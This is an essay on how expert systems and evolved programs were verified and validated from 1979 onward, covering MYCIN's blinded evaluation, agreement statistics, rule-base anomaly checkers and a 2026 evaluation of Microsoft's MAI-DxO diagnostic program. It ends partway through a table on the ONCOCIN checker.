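# Verification and validation of expert systems and evolved programs in safety-critical use, 1979 to the 2000s, and what it offers for assuring learned models

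## What were expert systems and evolved programs, and what did it mean to verify and validate them?

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialists' explicitly stated knowledge, usually as if-then rules, to problems in one field, such as diagnosing an infection or finding a fault in an engine. An evolved program is produced by a search process instead of a person. The process generates many candidate programs, scores them, and breeds new candidates from the ones that score well. Both kinds of program come from artificial intelligence (AI), and between the late 1970s and the 2000s engineers tried to use them where an error could kill someone. For that they needed evidence that the programs would behave acceptably. Software engineers called the work of producing such evidence verification and validation. Their established methods assumed that somebody had first written down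 what the program should do and had then written the program to match, which was often not true of expert systems and evolved programs.

### How an expert system reasons

Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divide an expert system into two main parts. The rule base (they call it the knowledge base) holds the facts and the if-then rules. The inference engine decides which rules apply to a case and draws conclusions from them. Buchanan and Shortliffe had helped build MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections, and had kept its medical rules separate from the code that used them so that an expert could change a rule without anyone reprogramming the rest.

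*The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article by Heckerman, uses a small rule base to show how the parts work. Mr. Holmes has a burglar alarm and two neighbours, Watson and Mrs. Gibbons, who may telephone him when they hear it. Mrs. Gibbons is more reliable than Watson, who is a practical joker.

1. If Watson calls, then the alarm is sounding (0.5).
2. If Gibbons calls, then the alarm is sounding (0.9).
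3. If the alarm is sounding, then there is a burglary (0.99).

An inference engine can run these rules in either direction, and the logic of the argument is the same both ways. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. Watson has called, so rule 1 applies and adds the alarm to the known facts, and then rule 3 applies and yields a burglary. In backward chaining, the engine starts from the question. To find out whether there is a burglary, the engine uses rule 3, which requires the alarm. The alarm depends on rules 1 and 2, so the program asks Holmes who has called. MYCIN mostly chained backward, so a session with it took the form of questions to the physician.

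The numbers in brackets are certainty factors, which range from -1 to 1 and measure how much the evidence should change one's belief in the conclusion, not how probable the conclusion is. If both neighbours call, the engine combines the first two factors as 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95, then multiplies by 0.99 to get 0.94 for a burglary.

Heckerman argues that this arithmetic misleads, which matters to anyone checking a rule base. Suppose Holmes remembers that an earthquake can also set off his alarm, and that the radio would report one. Two more rules capture this. A newscast is evidence of an earthquake (0.9998), and an earthquake is evidence that the alarm is sounding (0.95). Each rule is sensible, but when the newscast follows the neighbours' calls, the five rules together raise the figure for a burglary from 0.94 to about 0.99. It should fall, because the earthquake explains the alarm.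 The obvious patch is a sixth rule that counts an earthquake as evidence against a burglary, but then the newscast wrongly lowers Holmes's belief in a burglary even when nobody has telephoned.

Unlike a rule of logic, a rule about uncertain evidence can depend for its validity on how its premise became known and what else is known. An expert can therefore read and agree with every rule in the base and still have no assurance about what the rules do together.

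### Rules of thumb and models of a device

An assumption that a rule leaves unstated can matter as much as the number attached to it. Struss (2008), in *Model-based Problem Solving*, gives some rules for a car. If the engine does not start, the battery may be flat or the starter may be defective. If the lights are on, the battery is not flat. The last rule depends on how the car is wired, though it doesn't include that condition. A mechanic could use it for years, but it can give the wrong answer for a car with two batteries, because working lights no longer prove anything about the battery that feeds the starter.

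The alternative is to give the program a model of how each of the device's components behaves and how they connect. The program predicts what a healthy device would do, compares that with the sensor readings, and looks for a broken part that would explain the difference. Davis and Hamscher's *Model-Based Reasoning* starts from the observation that knowing how a device should have worked helps in troubleshooting it. Writers of the period called this kind of knowledge "deep" and the first kind "surface" or "shallow".

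Whether a builder could use rules of thumb or a model depended largely on the field. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a survey for NASA, the computer scientist John Rushby (1988) points out that every machine has a designer who presumably knows how it works, whereas in medical diagnosis even the experts' knowledge is relatively superficial. Struss adds that a model is also preferable for aircraft and nuclear plants because nobody wants to collect the failures needed to learn rules of thumb. One difficulty with models is that the program must still work out which model and which information are relevant to the situation.

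MYCIN's rules shared one format but held different kinds of statement. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by the system's builders, lists them. A rule could record a chance association, for example that a larger share of left-handed than of right-handed patients at one institution had caught a certain bacterium. It could also record a cause (streptomycin can make a patient deaf) or a definition. MYCIN generally treated all of these alike and still performed well, but a reviewer could not tell from a rule's form whether it would hold at another hospital.

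### How genetic programming breeds a program

Genetic programming does without the expert. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared the search for a good program with evolution, and they credit the modern form to John Koza, whose book on it appeared in 1992. In Koza's version each program is a tree. This one computes (x × y) − (x + 2):

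```
        −
      /   \
     ×     +
    / \   / \
   x   y x   2
```

The search begins with a population of random trees. The computer runs each tree and gives it a score, called its fitness, using a fitness function the engineer has written. If the aim is a formula that fits a table of measurements, the fitness function can measure how far the tree's outputs are from the measured values. The computer then selects parents, favouring the trees with better scores, and varies them to produce children.

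The two main forms of variation are crossover and mutation. Crossover swaps branches between two parents. If the parents are y − (x + 2) and 3 × (x × y), swapping the y of the first for the (x × y) of the second produces the tree drawn above and 3 × y. Mutation replaces a branch with a randomly grown one, so y − (x + 2) might become y − sin(x). The children replace some or all of the old population, the computer scores them, and the loop repeats until a tree is good enough or the engineer stops it.

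The computer can run every child program, but the program may not be correct. McDermott and O'Reilly contrast genetic programming with inductive programming, a related technique that typically works only with programs known to be correct. Genetic programming spends nearly all its time on programs that run but perform less well than they should, and it measures how well they perform by running them. An evolved program's good score therefore applies only to the cases that the fitness function covered, unless there is an argument for why the behaviour should carry over to other inputs.

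### Advising and acting

In aerospace, Rushby took "intelligent cockpit aids" for airliners as his main case. An earlier study for NASA had concluded that the most useful aids would monitor and diagnose faults, or help pilots plan fuel and thrust. As of 1988 none existed, though NASA's Langley centre had a prototype fault monitor. On the ground, *Intelligent Real-Time Monitoring* (Laffey and colleagues, 1988) describes an expert system connected to the Hubble Space Telescope that processed several hundred data changes each second and sent status messages and recommendations to the operator. Medical systems included MYCIN and, later, ONCOCIN, which helped doctors choose chemotherapy. Process industries wanted expert systems for control. Evolutionary search produced, among other things, an antenna for use in space and a rule-based expert system for medicine.

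These uses differ in what happens after the program reaches a conclusion. An advisory system tells a person, who then decides what to do, while an autonomous system acts on the conclusion itself. The Hubble monitor was advisory. The review *Intelligent systems in aerospace* describes LEADER, a system for detecting and correcting abnormal behaviour in a rocket engine in real time. Process control also had an intermediate arrangement, supervisory expert control, in which the expert system oversees a conventional controller that does the moment-to-moment work. Linkens, reviewing AI in control engineering, distinguishes this from direct expert control, in which the expert system does the controlling itself.

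An advisory system might need less proof than an autonomous one because a person can catch its errors before they affect the patient or the aircraft, but only if that person weighs its advice. Rushby reports folklore, without data, that users seldom do this. According to the folklore, they either ignore a decision aid or rely on it completely, and in the second case it has become an autonomous system "with a human actuator". Somebody would have to test whether operators do weigh the advice before counting them as a safeguard.

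### Two words with several meanings

Verification is building the system right, and validation is building the right system. Most authors repeat this distinction from the software engineer Barry Boehm, including Preece (2001) in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*. Verification checks a system against its stated specification, or against stated properties such as consistency. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need. Holmes's five rules could pass verification, since no rule contradicts another and the engine calculates correctly. They fail validation because they don't do what users need when there is an earthquake.

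Preece adds that verification is essentially objective, while validation of an expert system depends partly on judgement because it compares formal statements with informal ones. According to Rushby, people in conventional practice usually verify software by examining descriptions of it and validate it by running it. Rushby also notes that each activity catches errors the other misses, and that buyers of mission-critical systems often require a group independent of the developers to do both.

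Usage varied in this period. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, complains that people working on knowledge-based systems (another name for expert systems) used "verification" and "validation" interchangeably and that each author defined them afresh. Her own article is inconsistent too. She repeats Boehm's slogans, then defines validation more formally as checking that software complies with its requirements, which is very nearly what Preece means by verification. She also wants validation to show that the rule base conforms to current expertise, which is a different test because experts can be wrong. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, add three levels to the usual two: credibility (whether users believe the system), assessment (whether it fits the way they work) and evaluation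 (whether it is worth the money). In the same year Hoppe and Meseguer, in *VVT terminology*, offered the field a common vocabulary, which they explicitly called a proposal. A claim from these years that a team had "validated" an expert system therefore means little unless the reader knows what the team compared it with.

### Why ordinary assurance did not fit

In conventional assurance, engineers wrote requirements, then a design, then code, and checked each against the one before. Lydiard notes that this works when the requirements are complete, accurate and stable. The tasks given to expert systems rarely had such requirements. They were ill-defined and often relied on the skills of practitioners who had never spelled out how they reached a judgement, so engineers commonly had no requirements to check a design against.

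The way builders worked made verification and validation harder. They would make a prototype, show it to the expert, fix what the expert disliked and repeat the process. Rushby quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who described people adding a new rule whenever they find a case that the old rules do not handle, and said that the usual result is a program whose behaviour is poorly understood and hard to predict. O'Keefe and O'Leary observe that it is hard even to know when to validate a system that keeps changing. If each addition can disturb what was there before, as Holmes's sixth rule did, the whole system needs checking again every time. Genetic programming also works by trial and refinement, but the computer makes the changes and a fitness function, rather than an expert, is used to evaluate them.

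Builders of expert systems and evolved programs did not write the final behaviour line by line. An expert system's behaviour depends on its rules and on how the engine chooses among them when several apply at once. Rushby warns that this choice can depend on minor details of the input, so that two nearly identical cases get very different answers. A good result on one test case is then weak evidence about similar cases. In genetic programming, the engineer writes the fitness function and chooses the building blocks, and the search assembles the program. An expert can read and dispute the rules in a rule base, whereas an evolved tree contains only operations that happened to score well, with no reasons for them. However, an evolutionary search cannot start without an exact, computable statement of what counts as good, which many expert-system projects never had.

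Writers of the period disagreed about whether the technology itself was part of the problem. Lydiard blames the complexity of the systems and the way people developed them, not the technology. On that view, better project management would solve most of the problem. Rushby blames the development methods too, but also the technology itself, including the engine's sensitivity to small differences and the logical shortcuts its programmers took for speed. Holmes's alarm supports Rushby on this point, because no amount of orderly documentation would have made those certainty factors combine properly.

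O'Keefe and O'Leary think the main difficulty is that an expert system is both software and a model of human knowledge and reasoning. A model is never perfect, so the code can be free of bugs while the reasoning it carries out is mistaken. Finding such a mistake means comparing the system's answers with good ones. This is easy when the answer is a number, but when it is a page of advice, such as a tax plan, the comparison takes considerable expertise, and even then it may be hard to say how much two plans differ.

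## How do you grade an expert system when the experts disagree?

Medical researchers met this problem early, because doctors often disagree about what good advice is. The first formal study of MYCIN covered patients with bacteria in their blood. Specialists at Stanford, where MYCIN's builders worked, accepted 90.9% of the therapies it recommended, but specialists from other institutions judged them differently. Stanford doctors had helped supply MYCIN's rules, so the Stanford specialists may have been approving their own habits. The raters also knew which advice came from a computer, which may have swayed them in either direction. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) later acknowledged in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* that the possible bias and the specialists' disagreement about the best treatment for each patient made the results hard to interpret. They designed a second study to deal with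 both problems.

### The blinded MYCIN study

The second study concerned meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten deliberately hard and varied cases from a county hospital's records. They had to include one to three viral cases and at least one tuberculous, one fungal and one bacterial case.

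The researchers summarised each patient's history up to treatment and ran an unmodified MYCIN on the summaries. They gave the same summaries to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a postdoctoral fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student. The eight could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a ninth human prescription, so with MYCIN's there were ten for each case.

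Eight specialists from outside Stanford, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, then rated the prescriptions. They saw them in random order and in a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer. For each case, a rater first wrote his own recommendation, then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Yu and colleagues counted the first two marks as acceptable. With eight raters and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

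| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases accepted by a majority of raters, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
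| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest acceptance rate, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN compared favourably with the Stanford specialists, a weaker claim than saying it beat them.

### What ten cases can show

The modesty was justified, because MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and changing two marks would have erased that lead. Yu and colleagues did find a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers (F = 3.29, p < 0.01), but that result shows only that the ten did not all perform alike, which is unsurprising given the student's score of 30%. It does not show that MYCIN outperformed any particular specialist.

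The test's degrees of freedom, 9 and 70, imply that the analysis used 80 scores, one for each pairing of a prescriber with a rater. The test therefore gives some assurance that a different panel of raters would also have found differences between the prescribers, but not that these differences would appear with other patients, which matters more for a medical program.

Ten cases are too few to measure MYCIN's performance precisely. Counted by case, a majority of raters accepted its therapy in seven of the ten. If those ten were a random sample of hard meningitis cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 35% to 93%, which includes the specialists' average of 44%. MYCIN also missed no treatable organisms in the ten cases, but a program that missed one in every ten cases on average would still have about a 35% chance of matching that record. To show with 95% confidence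 that the rate is below one in a hundred, a tester would need about 300 cases in a row without a miss.

Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation. They used only ten because the patients were complicated and each rater had to analyse all of them and mark 100 prescriptions. They pointed to other tests of the program on several hundred cases, but those did not include the same blinded comparison with specialists.

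O'Keefe and O'Leary propose that the tester assume the system is valid and look for evidence against it. This makes small studies a particular problem, because a few cases seldom provide enough evidence to reject a system, and a poor one can pass. O'Keefe and O'Leary call the probability of accepting an invalid system the user's risk, and say that developers of medical systems must show it to be virtually zero. They also report that Hilden and Habbema object to the approach and would instead have the developer show that the system is good. That rule is safer for a program that can harm someone, but it requires somebody to specify beforehand how bad a performance is tolerable. Rushby called this a minimum competency requirement.

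### A ceiling on the score

MYCIN could fail a case because the raters disagreed with each other, so its score of 65% doesn't mean that it was wrong 35% of the time. In one case the patient had meningococcal meningitis and MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four of the eight raters had chosen penicillin too. The other four wanted to add a second drug, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN needed the approval of at least five raters, so it failed the case even though penicillin would have worked. In another case most raters agreed with MYCIN's choice of drugs for tuberculosis, but two rejected it.

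Disagreement of this kind limits the score anyone can get. If the larger group of raters averaged six out of eight, a prescriber who agreed with that group in every case would score 75%, the highest possible score. The specialists' results suggest that the actual limit was low. Three of the Stanford faculty had the qualifications that Yu and colleagues required of the raters, yet no faculty member scored above 62.5%. Someone qualified to be a rater could therefore expect a score from the panel much like MYCIN's.

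So a program's score from a panel needs to be compared with the scores the same panel gives human experts on the same cases. Even then, a program that was better than the experts might not score higher, because raters who held a mistaken view would mark down its correct answers. The choice of cases also affects the score. In six of the ten cases, the first microscope examination of the spinal fluid had found no organism, so the prescribers had less evidence to work from. Yu and colleagues expected that routine cases would have produced more agreement. Hard cases are good for exposing weaknesses, but they lower the highest score a program can expect and are a poor guide to how it would perform in ordinary use.

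### Choosing the gold standard

A gold standard is the answer against which a tester scores a system. Yu and colleagues used two gold standards, the panel's judgement and the organism that the hospital eventually identified, which gave different rankings. Faculty 5 had the lowest acceptance rate of the specialists but never missed a treatable organism, while Faculty 1 had the highest and missed one.

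Grading against the infecting organism is the more objective way to judge whether the drugs would have worked, but a doctor can do well on that standard by prescribing everything. The physicians who had treated these patients missed nothing, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. A standard based only on the organism leaves out the side effects and new infections that extra drugs bring, as well as the other organisms that a careful doctor would have had to guard against at the time. A panel can weigh all of this, but its grades also reflect the raters' own preferences.

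Many later projects used a simpler standard, the recorded answer of one expert. O'Keefe and O'Leary object that this counts every disagreement with the expert as the program's mistake. One of them had worked on a system for selecting personnel that turned out to be right in several test cases where the original expert had overlooked or misread something. If the expert is right nine times in ten, this standard gives a perfect program 90% and a program that copies the expert's errors 100%.

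Sometimes the system can be graded against what happened later instead, but an expert's decision can affect what happens. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the example of a bank that withdraws its support from a company because an expert predicts trouble. If the company is in trouble a year later, the prediction may have helped to cause it. Medicine has the same difficulty whenever a diagnosis determines the treatment and the treatment changes the outcome.

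### Agreement beyond chance

The rate of agreement, the obvious measure when a system is graded against another expert's opinion, can greatly overstate how well the system performs. O'Keefe and O'Leary note that about 95 to 98% of American firms do not go bankrupt in a given year, so a program could classify 95% of firms correctly without finding a single bankruptcy.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. In an example from O'Keefe and O'Leary, a system and an expert each sort 20 cases into categories A, B and C:

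| | Expert: A | Expert: B | Expert: C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| System: B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| System: C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 3 | 20 |

They agree on the 13 cases along the diagonal, or 0.65 of the total. But both choose A most of the time, so they would often coincide even if neither looked at the cases. To get the chance agreement, multiply the two raters' shares for each category and add the results:

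(0.65 × 0.65) + (0.25 × 0.20) + (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.4875

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (0.65 − 0.4875) / (1 − 0.4875) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here, 65% agreement gives a kappa of about a third, and with only 20 cases O'Keefe and O'Leary could not rule out chance at the usual 5% level. (They call this weighted kappa, but their formula is the unweighted one. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which is useful when confusing A with B is less dangerous than confusing A with C.) The program that calls every firm healthy gets a kappa of 0, no matter how many firms survive.

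Kappa is more useful for finding out whether there is a standard to test against than for finding out which of two raters is right, since two doctors who learned the same mistake will agree very well. O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend calculating it for the human experts before testing the system. If the experts agree, the tester can compare the system with their joint opinion. If they don't, comparing them in pairs shows who agrees with whom, but the tester still has to judge which of them the system should resemble.

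### Blind rating as a general method

O'Keefe and O'Leary describe the MYCIN design as a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal that a judge should try to tell a computer from a person by their answers alone. The name is a little misleading, because the MYCIN raters weren't trying to spot the computer and didn't know there was one. The design borrowed Turing's idea of hiding who or what wrote each answer. The builders of ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy adviser, used a similar method.

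Hiding who or what wrote each answer guards against several biases. A rater who knows that an answer came from a computer may be lenient or may expect superhuman performance. A rater who knows which person wrote it may mark down a rival or someone from another school of thought. Blind rating takes a lot of expert time, because someone has to put all the answers into a common form and specialists from outside the project have to read them. O'Keefe and O'Leary expected most projects to do it only once, just before release, which is a problem because builders kept changing their rule bases.

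*Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2000) turned blind rating into a repeatable procedure designed to handle disagreement among the experts. The experts and the system all solve the same test cases. The solutions are then mixed and stripped of names, and the experts rate all of them, including their own. Each rating is weighted by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how certain the rater was and one for his estimated competence on that case. The competence estimate depends on whether he admitted that he could not solve the case, whether he rated his own anonymous solution badly, and how the other experts rated it.

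Suppose one expert accepts the system's answer (a rating of 1) with competence 0.9 and certainty 1, and another rejects it (a rating of 0) with competence 0.4 and certainty 0.5. Multiplying competence by certainty gives weights of 0.9 and 0.2. The system scores 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82, whereas a plain average would give 0.5.

This is a sensible way to discount a rater who is guessing. It also catches experts who reject their own answers, a check the MYCIN study lacked. But part of the weight comes from the approval of colleagues, so an expert who is the only one to be right loses influence. Knauf and colleagues assume that the experts are omniscient as a team, though not individually. If a whole profession is mistaken, the procedure will produce a wrong score that looks reliable.

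Blind rating also leaves out the person who will use the advice. Yu and colleagues entered cases into MYCIN from written summaries, so they did not test whether a busy doctor would answer its questions correctly or follow its recommendations. They called for further study in a clinical setting, but MYCIN never entered routine use. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a partial remedy from accounting. In a test of EDP-XPERT, an expert system for auditing, auditors gave their own judgement, saw the system's, and could then revise theirs. A significant number of the relatively junior specialists changed their answers. The test measures how much the system influences its users, but not whether their answers improve, since the system may be wrong.

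### Testing against published diagnoses

When experts disagree about a diagnosis, pathology or later tests can often settle what the patient had. *INTERNIST-1, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) tested the program on 19 Massachusetts General Hospital cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as exercises. INTERNIST-1 had a far broader task than MYCIN, since it covered all of internal medicine and could diagnose several diseases in one patient. It performed about as well as the hospital's clinicians and worse than the experts who had discussed the cases for publication. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. They found faults that an accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. For example, the program could not reason about anatomy or the order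 of events, and it sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause.

By the 1990s doctors could buy such programs. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had prepared from real patients. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases, depending on the program, and no program came first on every measure. On average, only 19 to 37% of a program's listed diagnoses were relevant.

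Berner and colleagues also asked the experts for their own lists of reasonable diagnoses. On average, each program suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' list, but it also suggested about two per case that the experts had not thought of and judged relevant once they saw them. The list was therefore incomplete, and a tester who used it mechanically as a gold standard would have counted good suggestions as errors.

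### A medical AI in 2026

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published an evaluation of a diagnostic program, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science*. The program runs on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in words. It has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who keeps a list of likely diagnoses and one who argues against the leading diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, had set out the design. Like Miller and colleagues, the researchers took their cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but they used 304 of them.

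The physician or program being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full file and reveals a finding only on request. This tests whether the diagnostician knows what to ask, which MYCIN's written summaries did not test. When the diagnostician orders a test that the published case does not mention, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because the reply "not available" had hinted that the line of inquiry was wrong. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possibly problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

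A third model, the Judge, marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published one, and a mark of 4 or more counts as correct. The physicians who wrote the marking scheme set that threshold at the point where a doctor would still manage the patient in much the same way. To check the Judge, Microsoft's own physicians marked 56 diagnoses by MAI-DxO and 56 by human doctors. They disagreed with the Judge on only five of the 112, and in four of those they thought its marks were too strict. Kappa was 0.87 for the human doctors' diagnoses and 0.70 for the program's. The 0.70 is lower than so few disagreements would suggest because most of the program's diagnoses were correct, which makes chance agreement high. These results are good evidence that the Judge applied the scheme as intended, but weaker evidence that independent specialists would mark the same way. In the 2025 version, the Judge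 also ran on o3, the same model as the best version of the program it was marking.

MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the 304 cases, according to the Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). General physicians scored 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. With that many cases, the sampling error on the program's score is only about four percentage points either way, so luck cannot explain the gap, though it could explain MYCIN's lead. The physicians in the 2025 version had worked without any references, which made the comparison unfair, and the later version corrects this.

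Nori and colleagues also held back the 56 most recent cases until they had settled their methods. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers to them. MYCIN's testers did not have to worry about memorisation, because they could read every rule in the program.

Microsoft's choice of doctors to compare with MAI-DxO is less convincing than the choice made for MYCIN in 1979. Yu and colleagues compared MYCIN with specialists in the disease it was treating. Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with generalists. 박 relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that a hospital would give such cases to specialists or a team. Nori and colleagues reply that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases, and they ask whether a hospital team would be the right comparison. I think it would be for a patient with a rare disease who is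 already in a large hospital, but the comparison with generalists is more relevant to a patient whose only doctor is a generalist.

The 2025 version had the same problem with case selection as the MYCIN study. All the cases were difficult, and none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the program would diagnose a disease that wasn't there. The *Science* paper added patients from American emergency departments, and the program scored 80% on these cases while physicians scored 47%. This makes it less likely that the program's advantage is limited to medical puzzles.

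Microsoft's design mostly avoids the disagreement among experts that troubled the MYCIN studies, because it uses a question that has a published answer. MYCIN's raters had to judge what to do for a patient before anyone knew the answer, as doctors still do. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey made a similar distinction about a different study, published in *Science*, that compared a language model with physicians. That study was blinded, but he pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that it tested second opinions on the diagnosis, not real-time decisions or patient management. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that Microsoft's simulation did not establish patient outcomes either. The company plans to study the program with real patients at Beth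 Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

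## How can a program find errors in a rule base?

A program can find some errors by checking the rules themselves, without patient data or a working inference engine. If two rules give different doses for the same patient, at least one of them is wrong, and a program can find the pair without any medical knowledge. The builders of the chemotherapy adviser ONCOCIN wrote such a program while they were still collecting ONCOCIN's rules. Expert panels and test cases are useful only once the system runs, and Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explained in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982) that even hundreds of test runs can rarely guarantee a correct rule base.

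### Four kinds of anomaly

Other groups soon built rule checkers of their own, and they used words such as "redundant" and "conflicting" in different senses. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, replaced these with exact definitions of four kinds of anomaly. They write a rule as

L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ → M

The sign ∧ means "and", and each letter stands for a statement or its negation (¬). A rule's conditions are on the left and its conclusion is on the right. An environment is a set of facts that the user supplies about a case. A final hypothesis is a conclusion the system is meant to report, such as a diagnosis, while an intermediate hypothesis is used only by other rules. Experts in the field also declare some sets of statements impermissible because the statements cannot all be true, such as "male" and "pregnant". A statement and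 its negation are always impermissible together.

A rule is redundant if the system reaches the same final hypotheses in every permissible environment whether or not the rule is there:

```
professor(x) → has_phd(x)
has_phd(x)   → graduate(x)
professor(x) → graduate(x)
```

The third rule adds nothing, because the first two already lead from "professor" to "graduate". In simpler cases the rule base contains the same rule twice, or a rule that only adds conditions to another. "Tenured professors are faculty" is redundant if the rule base already contains "professors are faculty", and Preece and colleagues say the general rule subsumes the specific one. A rule that concludes "profesor" is redundant too, because no other rule uses the misspelt word.

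A rule base contains a conflict if some permissible environment leads to an impermissible set of conclusions. Suppose the experts have declared that nobody can be both staff and a student:

```
teaching_assistant(x)               → staff(x)
teaching_assistant(x) ∧ enrolled(x) → student(x)
```

An enrolled teaching assistant then produces a conflict.

A rule base is circular if some of its rules could fire in an endless loop. This can happen when each rule's conclusion is a condition of the next rule, and the last rule's conclusion is a condition of the first:

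```
has_degree(x) → graduate(x)
graduate(x)   → has_degree(x)
```

Finally, a rule base is deficient if some permissible environment leads to no final hypothesis at all. If an object's size can be small, medium or large, these two rules are deficient because they give no cost for a medium one:

```
size(small) → cost(low)
size(large) → cost(high)
```

This last definition only covers cases in which the system gives no answer. *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a later survey by Preece, calls a rule base deficient if it fails to infer a hypothesis that it should infer. That is closer to what users care about, but a program cannot test it from the rules alone, because the rules don't record which hypotheses should be inferred. If somebody adds the rule size(medium) → cost(low), the gap disappears whether or not medium-sized objects are cheap.

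### From anomaly to fault

Preece and colleagues treat an anomaly as a symptom of a probable error, and a person has to find the cause. The redundant rule about professors might be a deliberate shortcut that makes the system faster. It is harmless unless somebody revises the other two rules and forgets the shortcut. Some builders also deliberately write both a specific rule and a general one, so that the engine tries the specific rule first and uses the general one as a default. This stops working if somebody moves the rules to an engine that tries them in a different order.

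Redundant rules do more damage in a system with certainty factors, because the engine counts the same evidence twice. If the rule about Watson's call appeared twice in Mr. Holmes's rule base, one call would give the alarm a certainty of 0.5 + 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

The obvious repair for a reported error can be wrong. Suppose a checker reports that A ∧ B → M is redundant because A → M already covers it. The builder could delete the first rule, but perhaps the second is missing a condition and should read A ∧ C → M. Deleting the first rule would then remove a correct rule and leave the faulty one in place.

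Circular rules are often harmless as well. If the user can tell the system either that someone has a degree or that she is a graduate, the pair of rules above simply lets the system infer one fact from the other. Many engines also detect a loop before entering it. Suwa and colleagues thought that only conflict was certain to be an error among the inconsistencies they checked for. Even then, the error may be in the declaration rather than the rules. For example, a university that employs its own students as teaching assistants should withdraw the declaration that nobody can be both a student and an employee.

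### The ONCOCIN checker

Preece and colleagues compared five tools, which differed mainly in whether they could follow a chain of rules or only compare rules with each other:

| Tool | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCOCIN checker | Pairs of rules | Pairs of rules | No | Combinations missing from one table |
| CHECK | Pairs of rules | Pairs with identical conditions | Yes | Missing values only |
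| EVA | Chains | Chains | Yes | Missing values only |
| KB-Reducer | Chains | Chains | Yes, as a side effect | No |
| COVER | Chains | Chains | Yes | Chains, by a selective search |

ONCOCIN's rules were well suited to checking. Each rule set the value of one parameter, such as a dose, in a stated context, such as a particular drug within a particular combination of drugs. The values were certain, so the checker did not have to deal with certainty factors. It worked in four steps:

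1. Group the rules that set the same parameter in the same context.
2. List every parameter that appears in the conditions of those rules.
3. Make a table with one row for each possible combination of values of those parameters.
4. Enter what the rules conclude in each row, and mark rows with conflicting rules, redundant rules or no rule.

Suwa and colleagues show the table for the dose of the drug cytoxan in a treatment called CVP. The conditions involve three yes-or-no questions, so there are eight combinations of answers. Doses are in milligrams per square metre.

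| Blood counts allow full dose? | First cycle of treatment? | First cycle after major radiation? | Rules and doses | Checker's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rule 80: 250 | |
| No | Yes | Yes | Rules 667 and 67: 250, reduced for the blood counts | Redundant |
| Yes | Yes | No | Default rule 76: previous dose plus 50 | |
| No | Yes | No | None | Missing |
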